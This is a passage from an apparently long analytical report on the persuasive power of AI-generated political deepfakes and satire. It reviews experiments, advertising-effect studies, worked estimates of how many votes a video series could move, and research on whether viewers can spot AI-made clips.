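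The experiment was also too small to show that the two kinds of video were equally effective. With about 316 people watching each kind, it would often have missed a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations. The results suggest that an AI-generated speaker can argue a case about as well as a filmed one. But the experiment didn't test an attack on a politician, so it provides little evidence about whether a deepfake of Ossoff can damage him.

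News coverage has sometimes claimed more than the research supports. In March 2026 Reuters, citing strategists and experts, wrote that deepfake advertisements "appear to be effective", and mentioned a study in the *Journal of Creative Communications*. That study, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Deepfakes* (Momeni, 2025), analysed the comments under one Instagram deepfake of Hillary Clinton and concluded that people struggle to identify such videos and that the videos affect their opinions.

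Comments can show how people talk about a deepfake, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Those who comment are a small and unusual part of the audience, and someone who calls Clinton dishonest under a video may have thought so before watching it. Momeni did not compare the commenters with similar people who hadn't seen the video. The study is therefore not evidence that the advertisements work, though the strategists may be right that they do.

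### Human-made and AI-made advertisements

Campaigns also need to know whether AI-made advertisements are effective. In *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, Greenwood (2026) reports that two Syracuse University professors and the market research company Ipsos tested ten human-made and ten AI-made commercials on 3,000 American consumers. Viewers found the human-made ones more entertaining and more distinctive. On Ipsos' measures, the AI-made ones were about 14% less effective in the short term and 17% weaker at building the brand over time. Only 25% of viewers could identify an AI-made commercial with some confidence, so a general dislike of AI probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

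Greenwood names no outside funder in the article. Ipsos has a commercial interest, since it sells advertising tests and the study used its testing tool. Adam Peruta, one of the professors, concluded that advertisers have to test what they make, which is sensible advice but also benefits Ipsos. A more serious weakness is that the AI-made commercials came from briefs based on brands' existing advertisements. The study therefore compared original work with AI reinterpretations of it, rather than the work of two teams starting from nothing. With only ten commercials of each kind, a few unusually good or bad ones could also have shifted the averages.

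All of these advertisements were for brands, not political campaigns. The AI-made ones did best when they presented a clear problem and a solution, and worst when they told a subtle story. Many attack advertisements are blunt, so AI-made versions might lose less. If the 14% loss did carry over to politics, it would amount to almost $87,000 for the average AI-generated political advertisement on the Wesleyan Media Project's October list, which had about $620,000 of spending behind it. A campaign that saved less than that on production would have done better to film the advertisement conventionally.

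### What the flaws do to the estimates

Most of these experiments made people watch the whole video, which overstates its effect in an ordinary feed. If a deepfake lowers a politician's rating by 5 points among people who watch it, but only one in five people who come across it stop to watch, the average drop among everyone who comes across it is 1 point.

The same flaw may hide a real advantage of video over text. David Rand, who worked on the study with Wittenberg, suggested that video may catch people's attention more as they scroll, according to MIT News. If twice as many people stop for a video as for a written post, the video will do twice as much damage in total, even if it affects each viewer no more than the post affects each reader. Barari and colleagues' imitation feed was closer to real life, but people who know they are in a survey probably still pay more attention than they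 would when scrolling on their own.

Asking people for their opinions straight after they watch a deepfake makes its effect look more lasting than it is. In Hameleers and colleagues' experiment, most of the damage disappeared within days. Even a brief effect can matter if the video appears close to the vote. Voters may forget an April attack by November, but the false report of Catherine Connolly's withdrawal came out three days before the Irish vote, so it could have influenced voters even if its effect lasted only a few days.

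Showing participants a video only once leads researchers to underestimate its effect, at least for a campaign that releases a series. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text* notes that participants in the Irish experiment saw the fake stories only once or twice, while people often meet real misinformation repeatedly. When Americans in Hameleers and colleagues' experiment saw the Pelosi deepfake twice, it hurt her reputation more, although they found it no more believable. Six different episodes about one politician might do more damage than a single video, but probably less than six times as much, because viewers can tire of a joke or learn to expect a fake.

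Experiments with unknown or invented politicians probably overstate how much deepfakes harm famous ones. Participants know only what the researcher has just shown them about an unfamiliar politician, while most people have spent years forming a view of Pelosi. The results for invented politicians may apply better to city council or state legislature races, where many voters know nothing about the candidates.

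Publication bias, where journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, pushes the estimates up, especially those from small studies. With 278 participants in two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.24 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1, such a study could find a significant effect only if chance more than doubled the measured difference. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, searched 2,004 papers and found only 22 relevant studies of what deepfakes do to beliefs, memories or behaviour. The bias is probably milder here than in some fields because, after years of warnings about deepfakes, a finding that they have no unusual effect is also striking enough to publish.

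Nearly all of these experiments also used fakes meant to look real. But many people who make AI-generated political material want viewers to know that it is invented, as Daepp and colleagues found in India. An experiment with a fake Pelosi speech may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of an obviously invented video, such as the one in which James Talarico rewrites Genesis in crayon.

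## Does satire persuade, even when viewers know it is invented?

A viewer can know that James Talarico never rewrote Genesis in crayon and still conclude that he has no respect for scripture. Research on older satire suggests that jokes can have this effect, but it is small on average and varies a lot between audiences. Satire seems better at damaging a person's reputation than at changing minds about a policy. Very few experiments have tested AI-made satire of politicians, so most claims about its effects are based on studies of human comedians.

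### How a joke might persuade

To get the joke in the video of a mayor in a toga playing the violin while rubbish trucks burn below, a viewer has to recognise the mayor, remember the story of Nero fiddling while Rome burned, and connect it with the city's uncollected rubbish. People who are working out a joke and enjoying it have less attention left for objections, which researchers call counterarguments. A supporter of the mayor, for example, might otherwise have objected that the refuse workers were on strike and that the mayor had no power to make them return.

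Humour also gives viewers a reason to ignore the message. Someone who thinks "it's only a joke" treats the video as irrelevant to how well the mayor does her job. Researchers call this message discounting. Discounting works against the first process, so even if a viewer doesn't argue with the joke, it may not change their opinion of the mayor.

Discounting may wear off, though. In the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive over time because people forget their reason for dismissing it sooner than they forget the message. Suppose the toga video would lower the mayor's rating by 4 points if viewers took it seriously, but lowers it by only 1 because they know it is a joke. A month later, the original impression has faded by half, but viewers no longer remember that it came from a joke, so the rating is now down 2 points. The sleeper effect differs from continued influence, in which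 information keeps affecting people's judgement after they have been told it is false. Clark and Lewandowsky studied continued influence directly in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*.

Repetition may lead viewers to associate a politician with a trait, even if they don't believe or remember any of the scenes. If ten videos show a mayor idling in different ways, "idle" may become the first word people think of when they hear her name.

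### What experiments on older satire found

The main evidence on discounting and delay comes from two experiments published in 2007. In the first, 212 American undergraduates read one of four monologues by the comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the monologue funnier liked Maher more, read more closely and came up with fewer counterarguments, but they also discounted the message more. These are correlations, and a prior liking for Maher may explain all of them.

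In the second experiment, 204 undergraduates each read one of four versions of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy. The versions varied in how funny they were and in whether they were attributed to Rock. Students discounted the funny versions more, and those versions were no more persuasive at first. After a week, the comedic version showed a sleeper effect. Better memory may be part of the reason, since recall was about 62% for the funny versions and 39% for the serious ones.

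This is weak support for a theory that people often apply to political video. The students read transcripts, and with about 51 people per version, only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more between two versions would be statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that the sleeper effect is most likely when a message makes a strong first impression and people learn only afterwards why they should doubt it. A video of a mayor in a toga doesn't fit the second condition, because viewers can see immediately that it is a joke. A realistic video with a late disclaimer, like Ken Paxton's, is a better candidate. But the harm from the realistic deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma had mostly faded within a week, whereas a sleeper effect should have made it grow.

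The best-known case of satire hurting a politician is Tina Fey's impersonation of Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president in 2008, on the comedy show *Saturday Night Live*. East Carolina University's *Political Humor ‘No Laughing Matter’* describes how Jody Baumgartner, Jonathan Morris and Natasha Walth were already surveying college students aged 18 to 24 at the time. Of the 10,343 students who agreed to take part, 1,755 completed all six surveys. Approval of the choice of Palin fell from 40% in a survey that began before Fey's first sketch to 31% in one from the last days of the campaign, while disapproval rose from 39% to 55%.

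Those figures cover the whole sample, including students who never saw Fey. In the same weeks, Palin also gave a damaging television interview and debated Joe Biden. The better evidence is that attitudes shifted more among students who had watched Fey's parody of the debate. *Can Saturday Night Live affect how you vote?*, a blog post that reprints the paper's abstract, calls this an association. The students chose whether to watch, and those who did may also have followed the news about Palin more closely.

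According to Truthout, the pattern appeared only among Republicans and independents, because Democrats already had a low opinion of Palin. The abstract also links watching the parody to vote intentions. But Baumgartner told his university that he didn't think Fey had changed anyone's vote, and he called political humour "just a drop in the bucket".

Another study found that viewers who saw Fey's portrayal of Palin were more likely to describe Palin as rural. That fits the theory about repetition, although many voters wouldn't consider "rural" an insult. One of the study's two researchers warned in HuffPost that the popular story of comedians driving down a candidate's ratings was "probably not that simple".

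The largest summary of the research found limited evidence that satire persuades people overall. Burgers and Brugman (2022), in *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion*, pooled 70 studies with 22,969 participants. Compared with regular news containing similar information, satirical news produced more positive feelings and made people more likely to discount the message.

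The effect was stronger in some circumstances, which matter for AI-made videos:

| Satire persuaded more when | What this suggests for AI-made campaign satire |
|---|---|
| It targeted social actors, such as people | A stronger effect, since most of these videos mock a named politician |
| It appeared on television rather than online or in print | A weaker effect for clips on social media |
| The participants were students | A weaker effect on the general public than many experiments found |
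| The viewers were Republicans | An uneven effect, depending on who sees the video |

The experiments with Maher and Rock and the survey about Palin all used students, so their results probably overstate satire's effect on ordinary voters.

Viewers' reactions may also cancel out. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Cognitive, emotional and excitative responses to satirical news* (2022), participants watched either three satirical or three regular news videos about the same topics. Positive emotions moved some attitudes towards the message and others away from it, leaving no overall effect. Opposing effects like these may help explain the mixed results of earlier studies, which *More engagement equals more persuasion?* (2025) reports found large, small and no effects on attitudes.

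Satire persuades better when researchers measure its effect on a person's reputation. Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker showed 1,311 people YouTube videos that either satirised or directly criticised celebrities such as Tom Brady and Mark Zuckerberg. Viewers found both kinds equally critical, but the satire left them with a worse view of the target, according to SciTechDaily's *The Dark Side of Satire* (2025). In another experiment, 299 people saw a satirical meme about the football manager José Mourinho, a critical meme or just a photograph. The satirical meme harmed his reputation most, and the result was the same when the researchers replaced Mourinho with an invented man.

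Jazaieri thinks satire dehumanises its targets because viewers reduce them to a caricature, judging the whole person by one funny fault. In a final experiment, viewers judged the target less harshly after briefly imagining a friendly meeting with them. Meeting many voters in person may therefore protect politicians somewhat, and would help a town councillor more than a senator.

These results seem to conflict with the 2007 experiments, in which humour had no immediate advantage. The difference may be due to the subject, because people can dismiss a joke about profit-driven medical research, the topic of Rock's message, as a bad argument, while a meme about Mourinho getting sacked contains no argument to dismiss. But Jazaieri and Rucker deliberately chose targets outside politics, and party loyalty may give a senator protection that Steve Randall lacked.

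Comparing satire fairly with serious criticism is also hard. In one monologue, Maher argued for basing gun policy on the muskets of the Founding Fathers' time. The 2007 researchers tried to write a serious version, but the argument was ludicrous without the joke.

### When viewers miss the point

For *The Irony of Satire* (2009), LaMarre, Landreville and Beam showed 332 students at an American university a three-minute clip of the comedian Stephen Colbert playing a conservative television host. Colbert almost never broke character. In the clip, he interviews Amy Goodman, a left-wing broadcaster, about the Iraq war and insists that conservatives are right and liberals are wrong.

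Conservative and liberal students found Colbert about equally funny, but they disagreed about what he meant. The more conservative the students were, the more likely they were to think he only pretended to be joking and really meant what he said about liberals. Liberal students were more likely to see the performance as satire.

Ideology explained only about 6% of the variation in how seriously students took Colbert, on top of the 17% explained by sex, viewing habits and other characteristics. Frequent viewers of the show were less likely to think he meant what he said. The link with ideology resembles an older finding about the 1970s sitcom *All in the Family*, which LaMarre and colleagues also discuss. Viewers who shared the views of its bigoted main character, Archie Bunker, liked him and thought he had a point.

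LaMarre and colleagues also argue that misreading Colbert shaped the students' own opinions. Students who thought he favoured placing journalists with military units tended to favour it themselves. But they may have held that opinion first and assumed he agreed. Because everyone watched the same clip, the study can't separate the two explanations, so it is much better evidence about how viewers interpret satire than about whether it persuades them.

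This kind of mistake is most likely with deadpan irony, where a performer says the opposite of what they mean. Few of the attack videos of 2026 work that way, and the one of Jon Ossoff in a beauty salon is clearly not praise. With a deepfake, viewers are more likely to mistake the satirist's words for the politician's. This can happen even when an actor plays the politician. Many people attribute Fey's line "I can see Russia from my house" to Palin, who had said only that Russia is visible from land in Alaska.

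### What changes when AI makes the satire?

Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, sees AI parodies as part of a centuries-old tradition. In *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, he told Jackson that their scale, their speed and perhaps their realism are new. He called realism "a weird sort of concept" for things that are obviously fake.

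Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, examined 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election and found that 78% were unrealistic. The largest group, 43.5%, flattered their subject, while 34.8% were unrealistic attacks. Wack and colleagues think such videos may work through emotion, humour and association instead of deception, but they didn't test this and called for research on how the different types affect viewers.

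The most relevant experiment used satire to correct a false belief. In Lu's *Fighting fake news with fake faces*, 1,346 people watched either a real video of Donald Trump talking about government spending or one of three deepfakes in which he takes back false statements about wind energy. One deepfake was serious, one used gentle humour and one used biting satire. All three reduced belief in the false statements, but none changed support for policy. Scherer's *Lessons learned* reports that nearly 80% of participants recognised the video as fake.

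Scherer concludes that deepfakes can change beliefs even in people who recognise them. That is probably right, although the fifth of participants who did not recognise the deepfake could account for much of the average change. The experiment also did not compare the deepfake with a written correction, so the facts about wind energy may have changed beliefs even without Trump's likeness.

Among people who liked Trump, the gentle video corrected more false beliefs than the satirical one, and Lu found that counterarguing helped explain the difference. Biting satire may therefore provoke the objections that humour is supposed to suppress. In the survey about Fey, by contrast, Palin's own party showed some of the clearest changes. The results may differ because Palin was new to most voters in 2008 and Trump was not. If so, a campaign has more to gain from mocking a newcomer than a famous opponent.

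None of these experiments compared the same joke performed by an actor and by a deepfake, so the effect of using the target's own face and voice can only be inferred. Viewers who remember Fey's performance may also remember Fey, which reminds them that it was a sketch. A deepfake shows only the politician, so viewers might forget sooner that it was a joke.

Realism doesn't automatically make a message more persuasive. *Let's Get Reel* (Rosendorf, 2026) compared an AI-generated video about foreign policy with written versions of the same material. The video changed opinions no more than a long text did, and slightly less than a text with AI-generated images. The video was not satire, but the result is consistent with most earlier comparisons of deepfakes with text.

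Repeated episodes could help attach a trait to a politician. The Spanish project Iberian Son, for example, put the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, into parodies of films and old advertisements. *Deepfakes Parodies, Technological Spectacle and Digital Catharsis* (Paz-Rebollo, Bonaut Iriarte and Vicent-Ibáñez, 2025) analysed 1,919 comments on 57 of its TikTok videos, posted over about 18 months. Viewers knew the scenes were invented, and about 67% of the comments included laughing emoticons. Some followers compared episodes, mentioned earlier characters and asked for sequels. Only one comment expressed worry about AI.

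Many commenters treated the joke as true of Sánchez anyway. "Spot on, you nailed it," one wrote, and others brought up corruption or separatism even when the video had not mentioned it. Most seem to have disliked him already, so much of the repetition in a series may reach people whose opinions have little room to change. Fey's sketches, by contrast, ran on national television and reached Republicans.

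Paz-Rebollo and colleagues also argue that the videos stirred up political hatred. Some comments were violent, but about 4%, or roughly 80, were insults, and 2.5% were calls to action, including demands for a general strike and for votes for the right-wing party Vox. The researchers didn't compare these comments with those under ordinary news about Sánchez, which might have been just as angry.

Short clips also lose their context easily, as the Harris parody did. Someone who receives one Iberian Son clip from a friend may not see the channel's name or any other episode. *I know it's a deepfake* (Lu and Yuan, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,808 Americans watched deepfake parodies of politicians taking opposing positions on climate change, with or without an opening AI disclaimer. The disclaimer affected whether viewers understood the video and recognised it as parody, and their understanding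 was linked to how much they enjoyed, discounted and argued with it.

### Political speech, or defamation with an excuse?

Defenders of satire as political speech say it informs and engages citizens who would never sit through a policy debate. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Burgers and Brugman found that people learned more from satirical news than from material with no relevant information, but no more than from regular news. Satire is therefore useful mainly when it reaches people who would otherwise have seen no news. A survey of 800 young people in four Indian cities found only a weak positive link between watching political comedy online and political engagement.

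Satire can also correct falsehoods. *Fighting lies with facts or humor* (Boukes and Hameleers, 2022) found that satirical fact-checks reduced agreement with false information as well as regular ones did. Satirical fact-checks worked regardless of people's existing views, while regular ones worked particularly well on people who already agreed with them. But satire also made people who agreed with the correction more hostile toward the opposing political camp.

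These results come mostly from satirical news and fact-checks, whose makers try to get the substance right, so they don't show that voters learn anything true from a song in which Talarico wants to change the gender of everyone's children. A better defence of campaign satire is that ridicule expresses a judgement about people in power, and many legal systems protect parody for that reason. Voters learn nothing from the video of Sherrod Brown refusing to leave a party, but it expresses the fair opinion that he should retire.

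Critics answer that realistic satire can be defamation excused as a joke. Defamation is, roughly, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. According to Axios, state Democrats in New York asked election officials to investigate an AI-generated ad from the Republican campaign for governor because it allegedly lacked a required label. The Republican replied that the ad was satire.

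Jazaieri and Rucker's experiments support the critics' claim of damage, since the satirical videos and memes they tested hurt reputations more than open criticism did. But harm alone doesn't make a video defamatory, because accurate criticism also harms reputations. The critics need evidence that viewers who know a scene is invented still come to believe something false from it. Lu's experiment comes closest to showing this, because the deepfake changed beliefs about wind energy although most participants knew that Trump had never made the speech. It moved people towards the truth, but a video with a false message might be just as persuasive.

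A reasonable way to judge such a video is to state its point in one sentence, without the joke, and check whether that sentence is true or at least a fair opinion. The Ossoff series passes, because his campaign did report spending on hair and makeup, and whether that makes him vain is a matter of opinion. The Talarico song fails, because it presents him as supporting a policy he doesn't support. The Genesis video is harder to judge, because viewers could take its point to be either that Talarico's religious views are unconventional or that he mocks the Bible.

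Sponsors can defend almost anything by choosing the most innocent interpretation, and the Colbert study shows that people can understand the same joke differently. The song's makers could test whether it changes what voters believe by showing it to a few hundred voters, showing an unrelated video to a few hundred others, and asking both groups whether they think Talarico supports gender reassignment surgery for minors.

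## Could such videos change the result of an election?

AI-generated videos could decide a very close election, but most elections aren't that close. Ordinary political advertisements change few votes, and their effect fades quickly. Most experiments have found deepfakes no more damaging than the same false story told in other ways. The risk is greatest just before the vote and in contests where voters can't rely on party labels.

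### What ordinary advertisements do

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports tests of 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential election on 34,000 people during the campaign. In each of 29 weeks, a representative sample of Americans watched either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement moved people's rating of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, in the direction its sponsor wanted. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to rule out chance.

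The average effect was small, and it was similar for attacks and positive advertisements, and for Democrats, Republicans and independents, so the advertisements don't seem to have had a large effect on any one of these groups. A later notice, *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, corrects eight errors in the paper but changes none of its conclusions. For example, it corrects the largest gain in a candidate's rating in any week from more than 0.5 points to 0.43.

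Campaigns also run such tests themselves. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 videos that Democratic and left-leaning campaigns had tested on about 500,000 people through the company Swayable. The average video raised viewers' support for the sponsor's candidate, measured immediately afterwards, by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020, the increase was 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in other races.

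Publication bias can't have inflated these figures, because the researchers had every relevant test, including the failures. The 2018 figure is less reliable than the others because the researchers left out people who answered "no opinion", which was a more common answer in the control group. Four of the eight authors also have a financial interest in Swayable, but their paper does little to promote advertising, since Hewitt and colleagues expect the effects to be much smaller outside a survey.

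Experiments in real elections support that expectation. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 studies of campaign contact and advertising and added nine new experiments. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. There was less evidence on television and online advertising than on mail, phone calls and doorstep visits, but the best guess for advertising was also zero. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements that gathered more than 1.1 million impressions. They compared vote shares between precincts and found only a small effect, with a fairly precise estimate.

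Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day, most voters have heard all they care to know and use party labels to decide how to vote. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on those labels. They also sometimes succeeded in general elections when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side worked hard to find persuadable voters. A deepfake can falsely attribute an unpopular position to a candidate, as the song about James Talarico did, but the candidate can deny holding it.

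The effect of campaign advertising can disappear within a week, as Alan Gerber and colleagues found in a Texas experiment published in 2011. They randomly varied when and where Governor Rick Perry's television advertisements ran. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, Perry's support was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements aired. A week later, the effect was -0.17 points, effectively zero.

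At around $3 million a week, the heaviest advertising cost less than $5 for each Texan it won over, but the effect didn't last. In their calculations, Hewitt and colleagues used an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 for each vote it adds.

### How many votes could a series move?

Suppose that 5 million people vote in a state and 40% of them, or 2 million, see a series of videos attacking one candidate. If 0.5% of those viewers, or 10,000 people, switch sides, and a fifth of the effect lasts until election day, 2,000 people vote differently. Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin moves by 4,000 votes, or 0.08 percentage points.

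**Change in margin = 2 × share of voters who see the videos × share of viewers who switch × share of the effect that lasts**

These assumed inputs are not especially low. The share who switch is a little below the immediate effect that Hewitt and colleagues found in the 2020 presidential race, and I assume that more of the effect lasts than it did in Texas. The table shows what happens when the inputs change.

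| Scenario | See the videos | Switch | Effect that lasts | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 40% | 0.5% | 20% | 4,000 votes (0.08 points) |
| Twice the reach | 80% | 0.5% | 20% | 8,000 votes (0.16 points) |
| Effect equal to the 2018 survey average | 40% | 2.3% | 20% | 18,400 votes (0.37 points) |
| No time to fade | 40% | 0.5% | 100% | 20,000 votes (0.40 points) |
| All three changes | 80% | 2.3% | 100% | 184,000 votes (3.68 points) |
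| Effect fades completely | 40% | 0.5% | 0% | None |

In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. The starting example wouldn't have changed that result, even with twice the reach, but a stronger effect or a later release could have changed it. All three changes together would decide many elections, but that combination is hardly realistic, because the 2.3% comes from people who watched an advertisement in a survey, and a sponsor who waits until the last day has little time to reach 80% of voters.

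An effect that has no time to fade before election day changes the margin five times as much as one that has faded, so a believable last-minute hoax is more worrying than a joke that has circulated for months.

Almost any experiment would be too small to detect an effect of this size. A researcher would need about 157,000 people in each group to reliably detect a shift of 0.5 percentage points in an evenly split electorate, or somewhat fewer with good information about their earlier opinions. The deepfake experiments had a few thousand participants at most. Their results make a huge effect unlikely, but they can't rule out one large enough to decide a race like Georgia's.

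AI would also be responsible for only part of any change. If an AI-generated attack advertisement makes 0.5% of viewers switch and a conventional one would have made 0.4% switch, AI accounts for 800 of the 4,000 votes added to the margin in the starting example. At $200 a vote, the $187 million that Deck reported for the 2026 midterms would have won about 935,000 votes across all races, but filmed advertisements might have won just as many for the same money.

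Even a persuasive message can have little overall effect if it misses much of its audience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that, for some of them, covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot never had an opportunity to mention the policy to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade.

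The experiment is a good reason to expect a video to have less effect in everyday life than in a survey. But the tenfold gap doesn't apply to video, because a chatbot can only respond when someone asks a suitable question, while a campaign can pay to show a video to people who never asked for it. The experiment also concerned arguments about a policy, not an attack on a candidate's reputation.

### Could testing make the videos more persuasive?

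Some advertisements work much better than others. In Hewitt and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect, so an advertisement 50% better than average was not unusual. The researchers checked whether tone, emotion, new facts, production quality and other features could predict which advertisements worked best. Features that seemed to help in one election often didn't in the next, so a campaign that wants the best version has to test several.

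If effects follow a bell curve with that spread, the best of ten advertisements will on average be about 1.8 times as effective as a typical one, and the best of a hundred about 2.3 times as effective. In the starting example, the best of ten would change the margin by about 7,100 votes instead of 4,000, and the best of a hundred by about 9,100.

Real campaigns would gain less, because the differences between ads are small and a test often picks the wrong one. Hewitt and colleagues accounted for this in simulations of a US Senate race. A campaign with $1 million for advertising and testing gained 1,581 votes from testing, about 32% more than the 5,000 it would otherwise have won. A campaign with $5 million gained 15,197, about 61% more. Testing therefore favours richer campaigns, which can afford larger tests and show the winning ad to more voters.

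In the simulations, an advertisement costs $15,000 to make and each test participant costs $2.50. AI reduces the cost of production far more than the cost of testing. Twenty advertisements would cost $300,000 to make at the assumed price, but about $25,000 at the price of the one-minute episode in the earlier worked example. A campaign that could never have afforded twenty advertisements might therefore be able to make them with AI. But showing each one to 2,000 people to find the best would still cost $100,000, four times as much as making all twenty.

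Two things could make the gain smaller. Twenty versions of one AI-generated joke probably differ less in their effect than 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns, so choosing the best one would help less. The simulations also assume that the version that does best in a survey will do best among real voters. Hewitt and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this directly.

Better targeting might also help such videos change a result. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) reported that the data that AI companies gathered during the midterms would help them aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. But Velez and colleagues point out that the effects of such targeting have so far looked modest.

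### What happened in 2024 and 2026

Most people who looked back at the 2024 elections concluded that AI had not decided them. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) quotes Paul Barrett of New York University as saying, "This was not 'the AI election.'" Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, saw no massive last-minute campaign to mislead voters about polling places. The AI-generated material that spread furthest supported stories already circulating, such as the false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets.

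Jackson and Harper (2025) interviewed 20 people, including political consultants and AI vendors, for *Promise and Peril* and concluded that the threats people had feared from generative AI did not affect the outcomes of US elections. VICE (2024) reported that the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's elections in Europe.

These conclusions are plausible mainly because there was so little material. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. That figure leaves out anything they didn't rate, and it doesn't measure how many people saw each item. Spending on AI-generated advertisements was also tiny in 2024, but it was more than 3,000 times as high in the 2026 midterms, according to Deck, so the earlier elections are a poor guide to the later ones.

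NPR reached a similar conclusion about 2026, running Javaid's review that November under a headline that said AI-generated political ads "didn't sway voters". Talarico won in Texas despite being one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, and Republicans lost races up and down the ballot.

The verdict may be right, but election results can't prove it. If a candidate would have won by three percentage points and a series of deepfakes cut her lead to two, she would still win, and the videos would appear to have failed. Talarico might have won the Texas election by more without the crayon video, or by less if the video annoyed voters, but nobody can rerun the election to find out.

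Campaigns also seldom spend money attacking someone who is certain to lose, so heavily targeted candidates will often win even if every attack hurts them. Candidates who are behind may take more risks, such as using AI-generated videos, and their defeats would then make the videos look useless even if they helped. And in a bad year for Republicans, almost any method that Republicans favoured would have been associated with defeats.

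Wins by the videos' sponsors are no better as evidence. Ken Paxton used an AI-generated video of John Cornyn dancing and won the Republican nomination, then used one of Talarico and lost the general election. In Indonesia, the Golkar party released a video in 2024 in which an AI version of the dead dictator Suharto endorsed its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law won the presidency soon afterwards with Golkar's support, according to Michigan Public, though he might have won just as easily without the video.

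A sponsor could get better evidence by copying the Texas television experiment. It could randomly assign some areas to see an AI-generated advertisement, others to see a filmed one with the same message, and the rest to see neither. It could then compare vote shares to see whether the advertising works and whether using AI makes it more effective.

### Effects other than switched votes

A video can help its sponsor without persuading any voters. Jackson and Harper describe four campaigns that used AI conspicuously in 2024. Three presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, and a candidate in Pennsylvania used an AI-generated caller. All four lost but received wide news coverage. Attention can also bring in donations, as it may have for Spencer Pratt in Los Angeles.

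The target of such a video may have to spend money on a reply. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical* (Shuham, 2026) describes one of Talarico's own advertisements, in which he walks past television sets playing the attacks on him and denies supporting "sex change surgeries for kids". To answer the accusation, he had to repeat it in his own airtime. But he also used the attacks to portray Paxton as a liar, adding that "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another of his advertisements carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI".

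Some of the harm to candidates is personal. In June 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas posted an image of what looked like a female version of Talarico. PolitiFact reported that Google's AI tool Gemini identified the image as mostly or entirely made with Google's AI. One such image may be no worse than a rude cartoon, but a constant supply of them, or of sexual or violent ones, could amount to harassment and discourage people from running. Vote totals would not show this, so researchers would have to ask candidates and people who decided not to run.

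Turnout may be an easier target than opinion. The fake Biden call that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote took 20 minutes and $1 to make, according to the magician who produced the audio. Such a lie can work without changing what anyone thinks of a candidate, and if it arrives the day before the vote, its effect has no time to fade. But each supporter who stays at home reduces a candidate's margin by only one vote, while one who switches sides reduces it by two.

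AI-generated videos might also affect turnout without telling anyone to stay at home. Michigan Public quotes an observer of the 2024 elections who thought that so much polluted information had led people to "give up". A campaign might instead hope that the videos would excite its supporters enough to vote. *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported two months before the midterms that it was still unclear whether they would. If weariness keeps equal numbers of each party's supporters at home, fewer people vote but the winner stays the same.

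## Can viewers recognise AI-generated video, and do labels change its effect?

Viewers in a 2026 test failed to identify nearly half of the clips from recent video models as AI-generated, and most detection software performs badly on video from unfamiliar models. Labelling a video as AI-generated usually makes people believe it less. The label is less effective at undoing the harm to the person in the video, and it can make viewers trust the sponsor less.

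### What viewers notice

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) asked an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to sort real clips from fake ones. Each silent, five-second clip showed one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes made with seven recent video models, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, which consist mainly of swapped faces and altered lips.

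The volunteers called only 24% of the real clips fake, and were more than twice as likely to suspect a fake clip as a real one. If they had been guessing, they would have suspected both equally often, so the paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, goes too far.

Viewers couldn't tell one model's output from real footage. When LTX 2.3, a freely downloadable model, started from a frame of a real video, volunteers called the result fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as they called real clips fake. They correctly called 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 fake, and 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1. Each figure comes from only 100 to 130 answers, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

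The test left out much of what helps people recognise a political deepfake. Voters can listen to a politician's voice, and they may know what the politician thinks. They can also ask whether the scene is plausible, which is presumably why 89% of people in Barari and colleagues' research recognised the fake Trump resignation. On the other hand, the volunteers knew they were looking for fakes and could replay each clip up to ten times, which few people do with a video in their feed.

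### What detection software catches

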